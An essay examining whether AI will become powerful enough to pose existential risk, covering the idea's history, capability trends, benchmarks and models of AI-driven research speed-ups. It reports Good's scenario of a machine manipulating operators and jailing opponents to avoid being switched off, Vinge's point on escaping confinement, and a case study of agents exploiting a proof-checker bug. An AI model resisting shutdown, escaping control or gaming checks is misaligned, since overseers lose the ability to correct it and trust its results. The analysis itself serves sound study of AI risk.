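# Whether advanced AI will become powerful enough to pose an existential risk, and why alignment research often assumes that it will

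## What the premise says and where it came from

The capability premise is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will become powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Much AI safety research assumes this claim and studies only whether people can keep such systems under control. The weakest version of the claim is that AI could become this powerful. A stronger version is that it probably will, and the strongest is that it will do so soon, within years or a few decades.

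The claim that AI "could" pose an existential risk is the easiest to defend. The physicist Stephen Hawking argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. This makes machines smarter than humans possible, but it leaves open whether anyone will build them and whether intelligence is enough to destroy anything. Saying "probably will" requires evidence about where the technology is heading, and saying "soon" requires evidence about how fast it is advancing. In May 2023 some researchers dismissed existential risk from AI as science fiction because they were confident that human-level AI was a long way off, which was a reason to reject "soon" but not "could".

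There is also more than one sense of "could". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, counted the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk, because some people at the time feared that it would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. For Bostrom a risk exists as long as present knowledge leaves some probability of the bad outcome. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, added a point about error. Suppose an analysis gives a catastrophe X a tiny probability. The analysis may be flawed, so the full probability is

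P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose the analysis gives X a one in a million chance, but there is a one in a hundred chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, and X has a one in a hundred chance if it is. The total probability of X is then about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. This is a decent reason to take a poorly understood danger seriously, but it doesn't show that something that could happen probably will.

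### Extinction and disempowerment

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He classed the theft of a car as a personal and endurable loss, and genocide as local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning that they threaten to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the definition requires any such loss of potential to be permanent, he classed a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, as endurable. Humanity could eventually recover from either.

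Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because only extinction also removes everything that would have come afterwards. Bostrom roughly estimates that this would include at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives, assuming a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years. A reader who doubts that unborn people count in this way can ignore the estimate and still think extinction is about the worst thing that could happen to people alive at the time.

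Extinction is only one of Bostrom's four classes. The others are permanent stagnation, where humanity survives but never reaches the technology it could have had; flawed realization, where it reaches that technology but in a dismal form that nobody can repair; and subsequent ruination, where a good start later goes permanently wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*). In *The precipice* (2020), he gives it three forms: human extinction, a collapse of civilization beyond recovery, and a civilization that is intact but stuck in a terrible condition. Simply saying "extinction" would be too imprecise because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out at some point anyway, if only in the heat death of the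 universe, so the catastrophe has to lie in dying out early. Usage is still loose, and *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a scholarly review, treats "existential risk" and "extinction risk" as interchangeable for its purposes.

For AI, the important distinction is between extinction and disempowerment, which is humanity's permanent loss of control over its own future, whether or not people survive. Disempowered people might still live long and comfortable lives, as an adult under a guardian's authority can. Whether that would be an existential catastrophe depends on what one thinks humanity's potential consists of. It clearly would be if the machine ruler were harsh or indifferent. If the ruler were kind, someone who cares mostly about welfare might say that much of the potential remains, while someone who cares about self-government would say that it is gone. Bostrom's definition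 also uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, so machine successors with lives worth living could in principle fulfil that potential without us. Most of the argument about AI uses "humanity" to mean people, and treats their extinction or loss of control over the future as the outcome to avoid.

### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most cognitive work. A single system could do a shop's accounts, plan a school timetable, and learn an unfamiliar filing system about as fast as a new colleague would. Definitions vary, and the dates people predict for AGI vary with them. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Chess programs already have that lead in chess, and a superintelligence would also have it in fields such as law, physics and salesmanship. An agent is an AI system that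 pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps. Asked to plan a weekend in Lisbon, an agent might compare flights, pay for one and put the dates in the calendar, while an ordinary chatbot would only write an itinerary.

Capability is what an AI system can do when it tries, whatever its goals. A system is aligned when its goals and conduct are those its developers and users intend, and "alignment" is also the name of the research that aims at this. For example, an assistant asked to free up space on a laptop is aligned in that task if it deletes old installers and keeps the wedding photos. A misaligned system's goals or conduct differ from what was intended, as when a system told to bring the number of unanswered complaints down to zero deletes the complaints. Misuse is harm that people direct a system to do, as when a swindler has one imitate a grandson's voice and ask for money. In that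 case the system is doing what its user intends.

### From Butler to the Statement on AI Risk

The idea is older than the computer. *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the novelist Samuel Butler, appeared in June 1863 in the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. Butler compared the progress from the lever to the steamship Great Eastern with the slow progress of animals and plants, and concluded that people were breeding their own successors. They were giving machines a self-regulating power that would be to them "what intellect has been to the human race". Humans would come to live under machines as horses and dogs live under humans, and would probably be better off. The machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and make more of them. But Butler saw that this dependence would last only until machines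 could reproduce without help. He called for every machine to be destroyed at once, and wrote that if this had become impossible, human servitude had already begun.

The letter's tone is mock-solemn, and Butler did not explain how a machine might think. He added the idea that people could lose their supremacy without a war, by growing dependent on machines. Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2012), lists the letter in *AI Risk & Opportunity* as the first statement of machine intelligence as an existential risk. That is a little generous, since Butler described a comfortable kind of disempowerment. Extermination came later, in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots kill every human but one.

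Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, brought the idea closer to engineering in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme The '51 Society. He asked his audience to assume for argument's sake that intelligent machines were a genuine possibility. Such machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage people should expect the machines to take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing thus added the argument that machines would soon pass the human level. He did not explain how outstripping people would lead to controlling them.

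The statistician I. J. Good explained how machine intelligence could grow quickly. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and that one could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good thought it both necessary and dangerous, a view still common among people who build AI.

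Good also made an early attempt to explain the step that Turing had skipped. In a 1970 paper, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, he considered the suggestion that people could switch the machine off. He answered that the machine could recommend its own operators, advise paying them well, and choose older men with no fear of losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots, and have its opponents ridiculed and eventually imprisoned. At the start of this scenario, the machine has no weapons and relies on people following its good advice.

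Cade argued in 1966 that competition would push nations to give up control, because any nation that didn't hand its decisions to machines would be dominated by those that had. Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that physical confinement would fail, because a machine that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that let it escape. These thought experiments assume a machine already far beyond human ability, so they are not evidence that one is coming.

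Bostrom's 2002 paper treats the step from intelligence to power casually, even though he is a careful author. He lists ways intelligent life could end suddenly, roughly in order of probability, and puts "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after nanotechnology misuse, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation that we might be living in. In his example, people give the machine a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing them in the process. The capability premise appears in a subordinate clause, where Bostrom writes that this happens "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so".

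Twelve years later, Bostrom argued for the premise at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). He compared humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, and a machine with a still better brain might have the same power over humans that humans have over gorillas. This argument rests on a single case, in which the cleverer species also had hands, language and a very long time. The book also has chapters on decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power great enough to overcome all opposition, and on the skills that might produce one. Gregor Betz's reconstruction of the book's central argument, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), separates a claim about power from a claim about goals. The claim about power is that an early superintelligence would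 have the means to bring any resource on Earth, including people, under its control. The claim about goals, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system's cognitive abilities do little to determine what it aims at. Bostrom needs both to conclude that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. Separating them was the main contribution of *Superintelligence* to the premise, because a critic can now accept either one and dispute the other.

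On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence with a list of signatories. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center wanted to make it easier to voice this concern and to show people who shared it how many others did too. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and three winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize; Meta's leaders had not signed.

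The sentence contains no probability, date or mechanism, so a person could sign it while believing only that AI could become this dangerous. The press release's headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", went further by suggesting that the two dangers are of similar size, while the sentence says only that both deserve priority. Critics objected that AI companies gain when the public thinks their products are more powerful than they are, and the researcher Timnit Gebru complained that some of those raising the alarm had invested billions in the same companies. That is a fair reason to discount the signatures of executives, but it applies much less to the university professors who signed, and it doesn't settle whether the premise is true.

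### The chain

Put in order, the argument that grew out of this history runs as follows.

1. AI capability passes the human level.
2. AI systems take over AI research, which may speed up the rise.
3. Capability becomes power: money, influence over people, control of machines and institutions.
4. The power is enough to kill humanity or to disempower it permanently.
5. Something directs that power against people.

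The argument can be divided in other ways, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has divided a similar one into six premises. In the division used here, AI research done by AI would speed up progress, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Without it, capability might still pass the human level, only later, and people would have longer to prepare. AI research done by AI matters most to the claim that this will happen "soon", and to whether one system or company could get far ahead of the rest.

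The other four steps all have to hold, which is easy to lose sight of when each looks likely by itself. If someone gives each of them an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it have happened, the whole chain comes out at about 41 percent. (The arithmetic can be abused in the other direction as well, since a person who splits an argument into enough steps can make almost anything look improbable.)

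The capability premise covers the chain only up to the point where AI has sufficient power, so it can be true even if no catastrophe follows, just as a country can own enough nuclear weapons to ruin a continent and never fire one. The final step is from sufficient power to catastrophe. A misaligned system might pursue goals that conflict with human survival, or a person might misuse an obedient one. In another case, close to Butler's, people hand over one decision after another until they can't take them back, though no person or system intends harm. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls risks that build up gradually like this accumulative, and abrupt ones decisive. Alignment researchers work mainly on the final step, and mostly on misaligned systems.

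## Whether AI capability will keep rising past the human level

AI models have grown more capable mainly because developers train them with more computing power, more data and better algorithms. Computing power, or compute, is the number of calculations used to train a model. The data used to be mostly text from the internet, but models now generate a growing share of it. An algorithm is the procedure by which a model learns, and a better one gets the same result from fewer calculations.

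*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives a rough estimate of this growth. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about threefold a year. Multiplying these factors gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", as if developers got ten times as much of last year's hardware every year. All three factors are uncertain, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

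Scaling laws connect these inputs to performance. Researchers train models with different amounts of compute and measure each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next word in text it has not seen. The results lie close to a power law:

L(C) = (C<sub>0</sub> / C)<sup>α</sup>

Here L is the loss, C is compute, and C<sub>0</sub> and α are constants that researchers fit to the measurements. Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that α is about 0.05 for language models. Ten times as much compute then multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times as much compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that increase takes only about six years.

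Similar laws hold for model size and the amount of training data, and the two have to grow together. DeepMind's Chinchilla model beat larger models that had been trained on too little text.

Scaling laws don't predict which abilities will appear as a model's loss falls, though, and abilities are what make a model useful. Genewein and colleagues think that exponential growth in effective compute could bring anything from linear to exponential growth in capability. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts the regularity of scaling laws among the forecasting inputs with real predictive value. Even so, people have to test models to find out what they can do.

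### Two measures of the trend

Researchers usually measure AI capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Models tend to improve quickly, and once most good ones score near the top, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent in early 2026. Later that year, its successor Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

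Epoch AI, a research organization, built the Epoch Capabilities Index to get around this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Each model gets a capability number and each benchmark gets a difficulty number. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI chooses the numbers that best fit all the known scores at once. Scores from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one make it possible to place the two on the same scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

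Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the earlier kind of model. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models that month, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Extending the newer trend gives a best score of about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 164 to 174. The actual record that month was 174, at the very top of the interval, and Epoch AI's newsletter credited it to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Scores shift by a point or two when Epoch AI refits the index, so comparisons are safer within one version. On Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page, Gemini 3 Pro, the leader in mid-November 2025, scores 153 and the best model since then scores 173, a rise of 20 points in about a year.

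Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but nobody knows whether going from 160 to 161 on a capability measure is as big an improvement as going from 130 to 131. I think Lewis is right, and this weakens claims that progress has accelerated, such as the claim that AI now improves more than twice as fast as it did before 2024. It does much less to weaken the claim that models keep getting better, which depends only on the order of the scores.

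METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then had models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve for how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

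P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>)

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The constant h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon and a β of 0.86 would complete about 80 percent of one-hour tasks, half of five-hour tasks and 20 percent of 25-hour tasks.

METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the time horizon was doubling every seven months, or roughly tripling each year. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes (a METR researcher explains this figure in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus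 4.6 was released with a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

METR published a new version on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold rise each year. Cotra's figure of 40 hours, which was meant to be near the top of the plausible range, turned out to be about right.

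The recent figures are less exact than the early ones. Most tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026), so few were long enough to test a model that could do a day's work. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. The new version of the test adds much longer tasks, but researchers often have to estimate how long a very long task would take a person, because paying someone to spend weeks on it is expensive.

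A one-week time horizon on METR's tasks doesn't necessarily mean that a model can replace an employee for a week. METR's tasks come with instructions, while an employee's work depends on knowing things like what the boss meant last month and which customer is about to leave. The model would also fail about half of the tasks of that length, so somebody would need to check its work.

### Why the human level is not a ceiling

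It is hard to see why AI would level off at human intelligence. Human ability is limited by the size of the brain and by what a person can learn in one lifetime, and neither limit applies to a data centre. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of computers that grow with compute. A model can read several books in seconds, and faster hardware makes it think faster. Developers can copy a trained model along with everything it has learned, whereas every new doctor has to go through medical school. Even if no single model were cleverer than a good engineer, no human organization could match a million copies running at many times human speed.

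One serious reason to expect a plateau is that models learn largely from what people have written, and a perfect imitator of people would only be as good as people. But developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. If a computer can check the answer, the model doesn't need a human example. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any human at chess by playing against itself.

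Chess is a small world with fixed rules, so for a long time it was fair to doubt that this would carry over to anything much broader. In 2026 it carried over to research mathematics:

- On 8 September, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of a fluid always have well-behaved solutions. The AI system proved that, with an outside force on the fluid, a solution can break down in finite time.
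- In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computer scientists had used this hypothesis, which concerns how long it takes to solve a basic kind of logic puzzle, to argue that many other problems are hard.
- In November came an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

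Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports smaller results: the models solved two open problems in black hole physics and, in 30 hours, translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

Some of the world's best mathematicians had tried and failed to solve these famous problems. So AI has passed the human level in at least one kind of work that people regard as deeply intellectual, and it is now hard to defend the idea that AI can only recombine what experts already know. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to wait for an experiment. The Navier–Stokes result also reportedly took as many as 10,000 agents and many millions of dollars' worth of compute.

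The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman thinks these proofs show less than they seem to. In *Will AI kill us all* (2026), he argues that the creative core of mathematics is inventing concepts, and that proving theorems comes second. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then transformed algebra by using the symmetries of the solutions to explain why. Klainerman doubts that a system trained to score well on goals that people set could do what Galois did. In a July 2026 lecture, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year, predicted instead that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and useful definitions.

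The proofs of 2026 don't show which of them is right. But Klainerman is asking for much more than sceptics used to, and the objection matters less for the capability premise than for the future of mathematics. A system that never founds a new branch of algebra could still be better than any person at finding flaws in software or designing molecules.

### How AI might get from human level to superintelligence

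*From AGI to ASI* reserves the term "superintelligence" for a system that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean only a system at about the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks. They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could run at the same time.

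Developers might push AI past the human level simply by training larger models with more compute and data. They might also find a new kind of architecture, though such a discovery is close to impossible to forecast. Many human-level systems could divide up work and become far more capable together, as a research institute is more capable than any one scientist in it. AI systems could also take over AI research, which would speed up all of these developments.

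The same report lists possible obstacles to further progress. Data or money may run short, the present kind of neural network may turn out to be insufficient, and research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Governments or the public may also decide to slow things down. Genewein and colleagues leave open how likely each obstacle is and how much delay it would cause, which could range from a minor setback to years without progress.

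A less familiar obstacle is that developers can only train a model towards something they can measure, which gets difficult once models do work that people can't judge. In one case study, a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Others soon copied the trick, though some objected and tried to alert the organizers. Training on results like these would make a model better at exploiting the checker without improving its mathematics.

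Even a superintelligence would face limits on what it could achieve. A drug trial takes as long as the disease takes to respond, and thinking faster doesn't make a chemical reaction run faster. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would not be guaranteed to find a cure for ageing, for example. But these limits give no reason to expect AI's intelligence to stop at the human level.

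### Do benchmarks overstate practical ability?

Sarma and colleagues note that test questions often leak into training data, so a model may be recalling an answer it seems to have worked out. Leading benchmarks also tend to saturate within two years. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes how people interpret the time-horizon chart. People often share it as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers, but it measures performance on software engineering tasks.

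The best recent evidence for this objection comes from the organizations that publish the impressive trends. Epoch AI gave real tasks from its staff's work to six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In its November update, METR reported asking models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

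Both results fit what we know about training. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly check the answer, as it can with code and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

So this objection stands, and I think it is the strongest of those discussed here. Leaked answers can't explain how a model solved a problem that nobody had solved before, but a model can be superhuman at proofs and still lack the judgement needed to work well with others. We don't yet know whether models' judgement is improving slowly or just started at a lower level. The finding that no model met the standard doesn't show how close any of them came, and there are too few measurements over time to show a trend.

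### Do current systems lack something essential?

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that language models are the wrong way to reach human-level intelligence. LeCun and Jacob Browning wrote in 2023 that a system trained on language alone would never come close to it, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". They think a system has to learn about the world by interacting with it. *Are AI existential risks real*, a 2025 Brookings commentary, cites this argument alongside several others. According to a March 2025 report, 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail at complicated versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

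LeCun and Browning may be right about a system that learns only from language, but the leading models no longer learn that way. Genewein and colleagues agree with the sceptics that scaling up text prediction alone is not enough for AGI, but they write that later stages of training, often with reinforcement learning, have started to use as much compute as the original text prediction, or more. Models also run programs, search for information and spend longer on hard problems. The survey result is therefore weaker evidence against the capability premise than it seems, because the "current approaches" of March 2025 already differ from those of late 2026, and the premise doesn't depend on any particular design.

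The results of 2026 count most heavily against the broader claim that these models can't really reason. People can still argue about what "really" means, but if failing at hard puzzles was evidence against reasoning, refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis must be evidence for it.

Learning from experience remains a weak point for AI. A person who starts a new job gets better at it every week, while a model mostly stays as it was when training ended. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presented a benchmark, built on a complex board game, which suggests that AI systems struggle to improve through their own attempts. Genewein and colleagues describe a philosophical version of this objection, which they call the abstraction barrier. They think a modern model trained only on texts from before Newton would be highly unlikely ever to arrive at general relativity, because it would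 lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. They add that even if this barrier limits each individual model, large groups of models might still far exceed human ability.

### Could the inputs run short?

Researchers estimate that developers will run out of high-quality human text later this decade. Models can generate more, but a model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output tends to get worse. The better method is to have a model use a lot of computation on a problem, keep only the good answers and train the next model on those. This resembles how AlphaZero learned, and it works best where answers can be checked automatically. The shortage of text therefore threatens progress in mathematics and programming less than progress in judgement.

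Money is a firmer limit, because a budget that grows 2.5-fold a year grows almost a hundredfold in five years. AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and a hundred times that would be a large part of the world economy, so growth in spending has to slow down, probably quite soon. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still multiply what a fixed budget buys by at least four each year. At that rate, halving the loss in the earlier example would take ten years instead of six.

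Progress in algorithms could stall as well. Research tends to need more people as a field matures. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips, for example, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Much of the argument about AI speeding up its own development is over how far AI systems doing research could make up for this.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training, so developers could increase it very quickly. Once it takes up a sizable share of all compute, it can grow only as fast as total compute, and the post predicts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. The November 2026 figures don't show this yet. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators who had unusual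 access to the company looked for signs of a limit. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

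### The argument that dangerous systems are not close

In a July 2025 commentary, Brookings combined several of these objections and concluded that AI firms were "not very close" to a system that could threaten humanity. It argued that training ever larger models had stopped producing large gains, citing GPT-4.5 as only a modest improvement, and saw no sign of progress as rapid as in 2022 and 2023. It also found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician.

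The assessment of GPT-4.5 was reasonable, since the model scores about 138 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, below the 143 of o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier. But the conclusion that overall progress had slowed was wrong. Reasoning models were already improving faster than their predecessors had, and the best score on the index has since risen by more than 20 points. The claim about technicians is also out of date. METR (2026) thinks it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research, but that is a far more demanding standard than the one Brookings said no system was near.

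Brookings also argued, correctly, that exponential growth in a finite world has to end. But that doesn't tell us when, and in mathematics AI passed the best humans before growth ended. Its observation that recent gains were limited to fields with clear answers, such as science, mathematics and coding, has held up much better. If judgement continues to lag, a system that could threaten humanity may be further away than the time horizons suggest, unless the skills it would need are ones whose results a computer can check. Breaking into a computer network is one such skill, because a computer can check whether the attempt worked.

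## Whether AI research done by AI would speed this up

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. This becomes recursive self-improvement when AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. I. J. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses his phrase for a speed-up that would compress years of progress into months or less.

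The capability premise doesn't depend on such a speed-up, but a large one would make the danger harder to handle, mainly because people would have less time to respond. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, then in the year a parliament took to pass a law on AI, the technology would advance as much as it now does in ten years.

Faster research would also widen the gaps between rival companies, and between AI and the people who supervise it. If research went ten times faster, a company three months behind its rival would be missing what is now two and a half years of progress. Ord (2026) adds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that bigger jumps from one model to the next would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful models do. A misaligned model that took part in the research could also corrupt all of its successors.

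### How the loop would work

AI can help improve both hardware and software. Better chips need factories and data centres that take years to build, while a company can use a better algorithm almost at once. Much of the recent research is therefore about whether software improvements alone could keep the loop going with a roughly fixed stock of chips.

Even a fixed stock of compute could support a very large AI workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day, where a token is a short piece of text. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would fill a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's compute could do the work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that the leading companies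 employ. The estimate assumes that a model as good as a human expert would need about as much compute to run as today's models do, which nobody knows yet.

Suppose these AI researchers find a way to run the same model on half the compute. The company can then run twice as many of them to look for the next improvement. Whether that improvement comes sooner than the last one depends on how much harder it is to find.

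### A model of the growth

Economists have a formula for this contest between growing effort and harder problems, and several recent papers apply it to AI:

g = k · R<sup>λ</sup> · A<sup>−β</sup>

Here A is the level of AI software, for example how much a model can do with a given amount of compute. R is research effort, the number of human and AI researchers adjusted for how fast they work. The rate of improvement, g, is the percentage by which A grows each year, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace.

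The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41 percent faster, because they duplicate work and get in each other's way. The exponent β describes how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same team makes progress half as fast once the software is twice as good.

As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software means more researchers, so R rises in step with A. Putting A in the place of R gives

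g = k · A<sup>λ−β</sup>

Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, and slows down if it is smaller. Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes 2<sup>−(λ−β)</sup> times as long as the one before it. Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold, and small differences between the exponents have a large effect on how long that takes:

| λ − β | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
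|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 months | 70 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 120 months |
| −0.2 | 42 months | 242 months |

With λ − β at 0.2, the time per doubling shrinks so fast that the formula, taken literally, predicts infinitely many doublings, and so infinitely good software, within 93 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this, and takes it as a sign that the formula must stop applying before then.

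He also points out that the formula treats improvement as continuous, whereas a company has to find an improvement, build it into a model and put that model to work before the next round can start. If a round can never take less than, say, a week, only finitely many rounds fit into any period, so the software can't become infinitely good by any date. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and a thousandfold improvement in a few years would be a shock whether or not growth eventually levels off.

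In many versions of the model, A measures only efficiency, so better software gives a company more AI researchers but not cleverer ones. Ord sees these versions as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would require very fast growth to continue over many rounds of self-improvement, but that research normally yields less and less as the easy ideas run out. Agriculture, drug development and computer chips have all needed more and more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate.

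In the model's terms, Thorstad is saying that β is large. He is right that Good moved too quickly when he wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion. But the record of other fields doesn't settle the question for AI. Their products, such as better varieties of wheat, add little to the research workforce, whereas better AI software would add AI researchers. The outcome depends on whether that workforce grows fast enough to make up for the problems getting harder.

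Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing in each. The estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The difference of 0.39 means that each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

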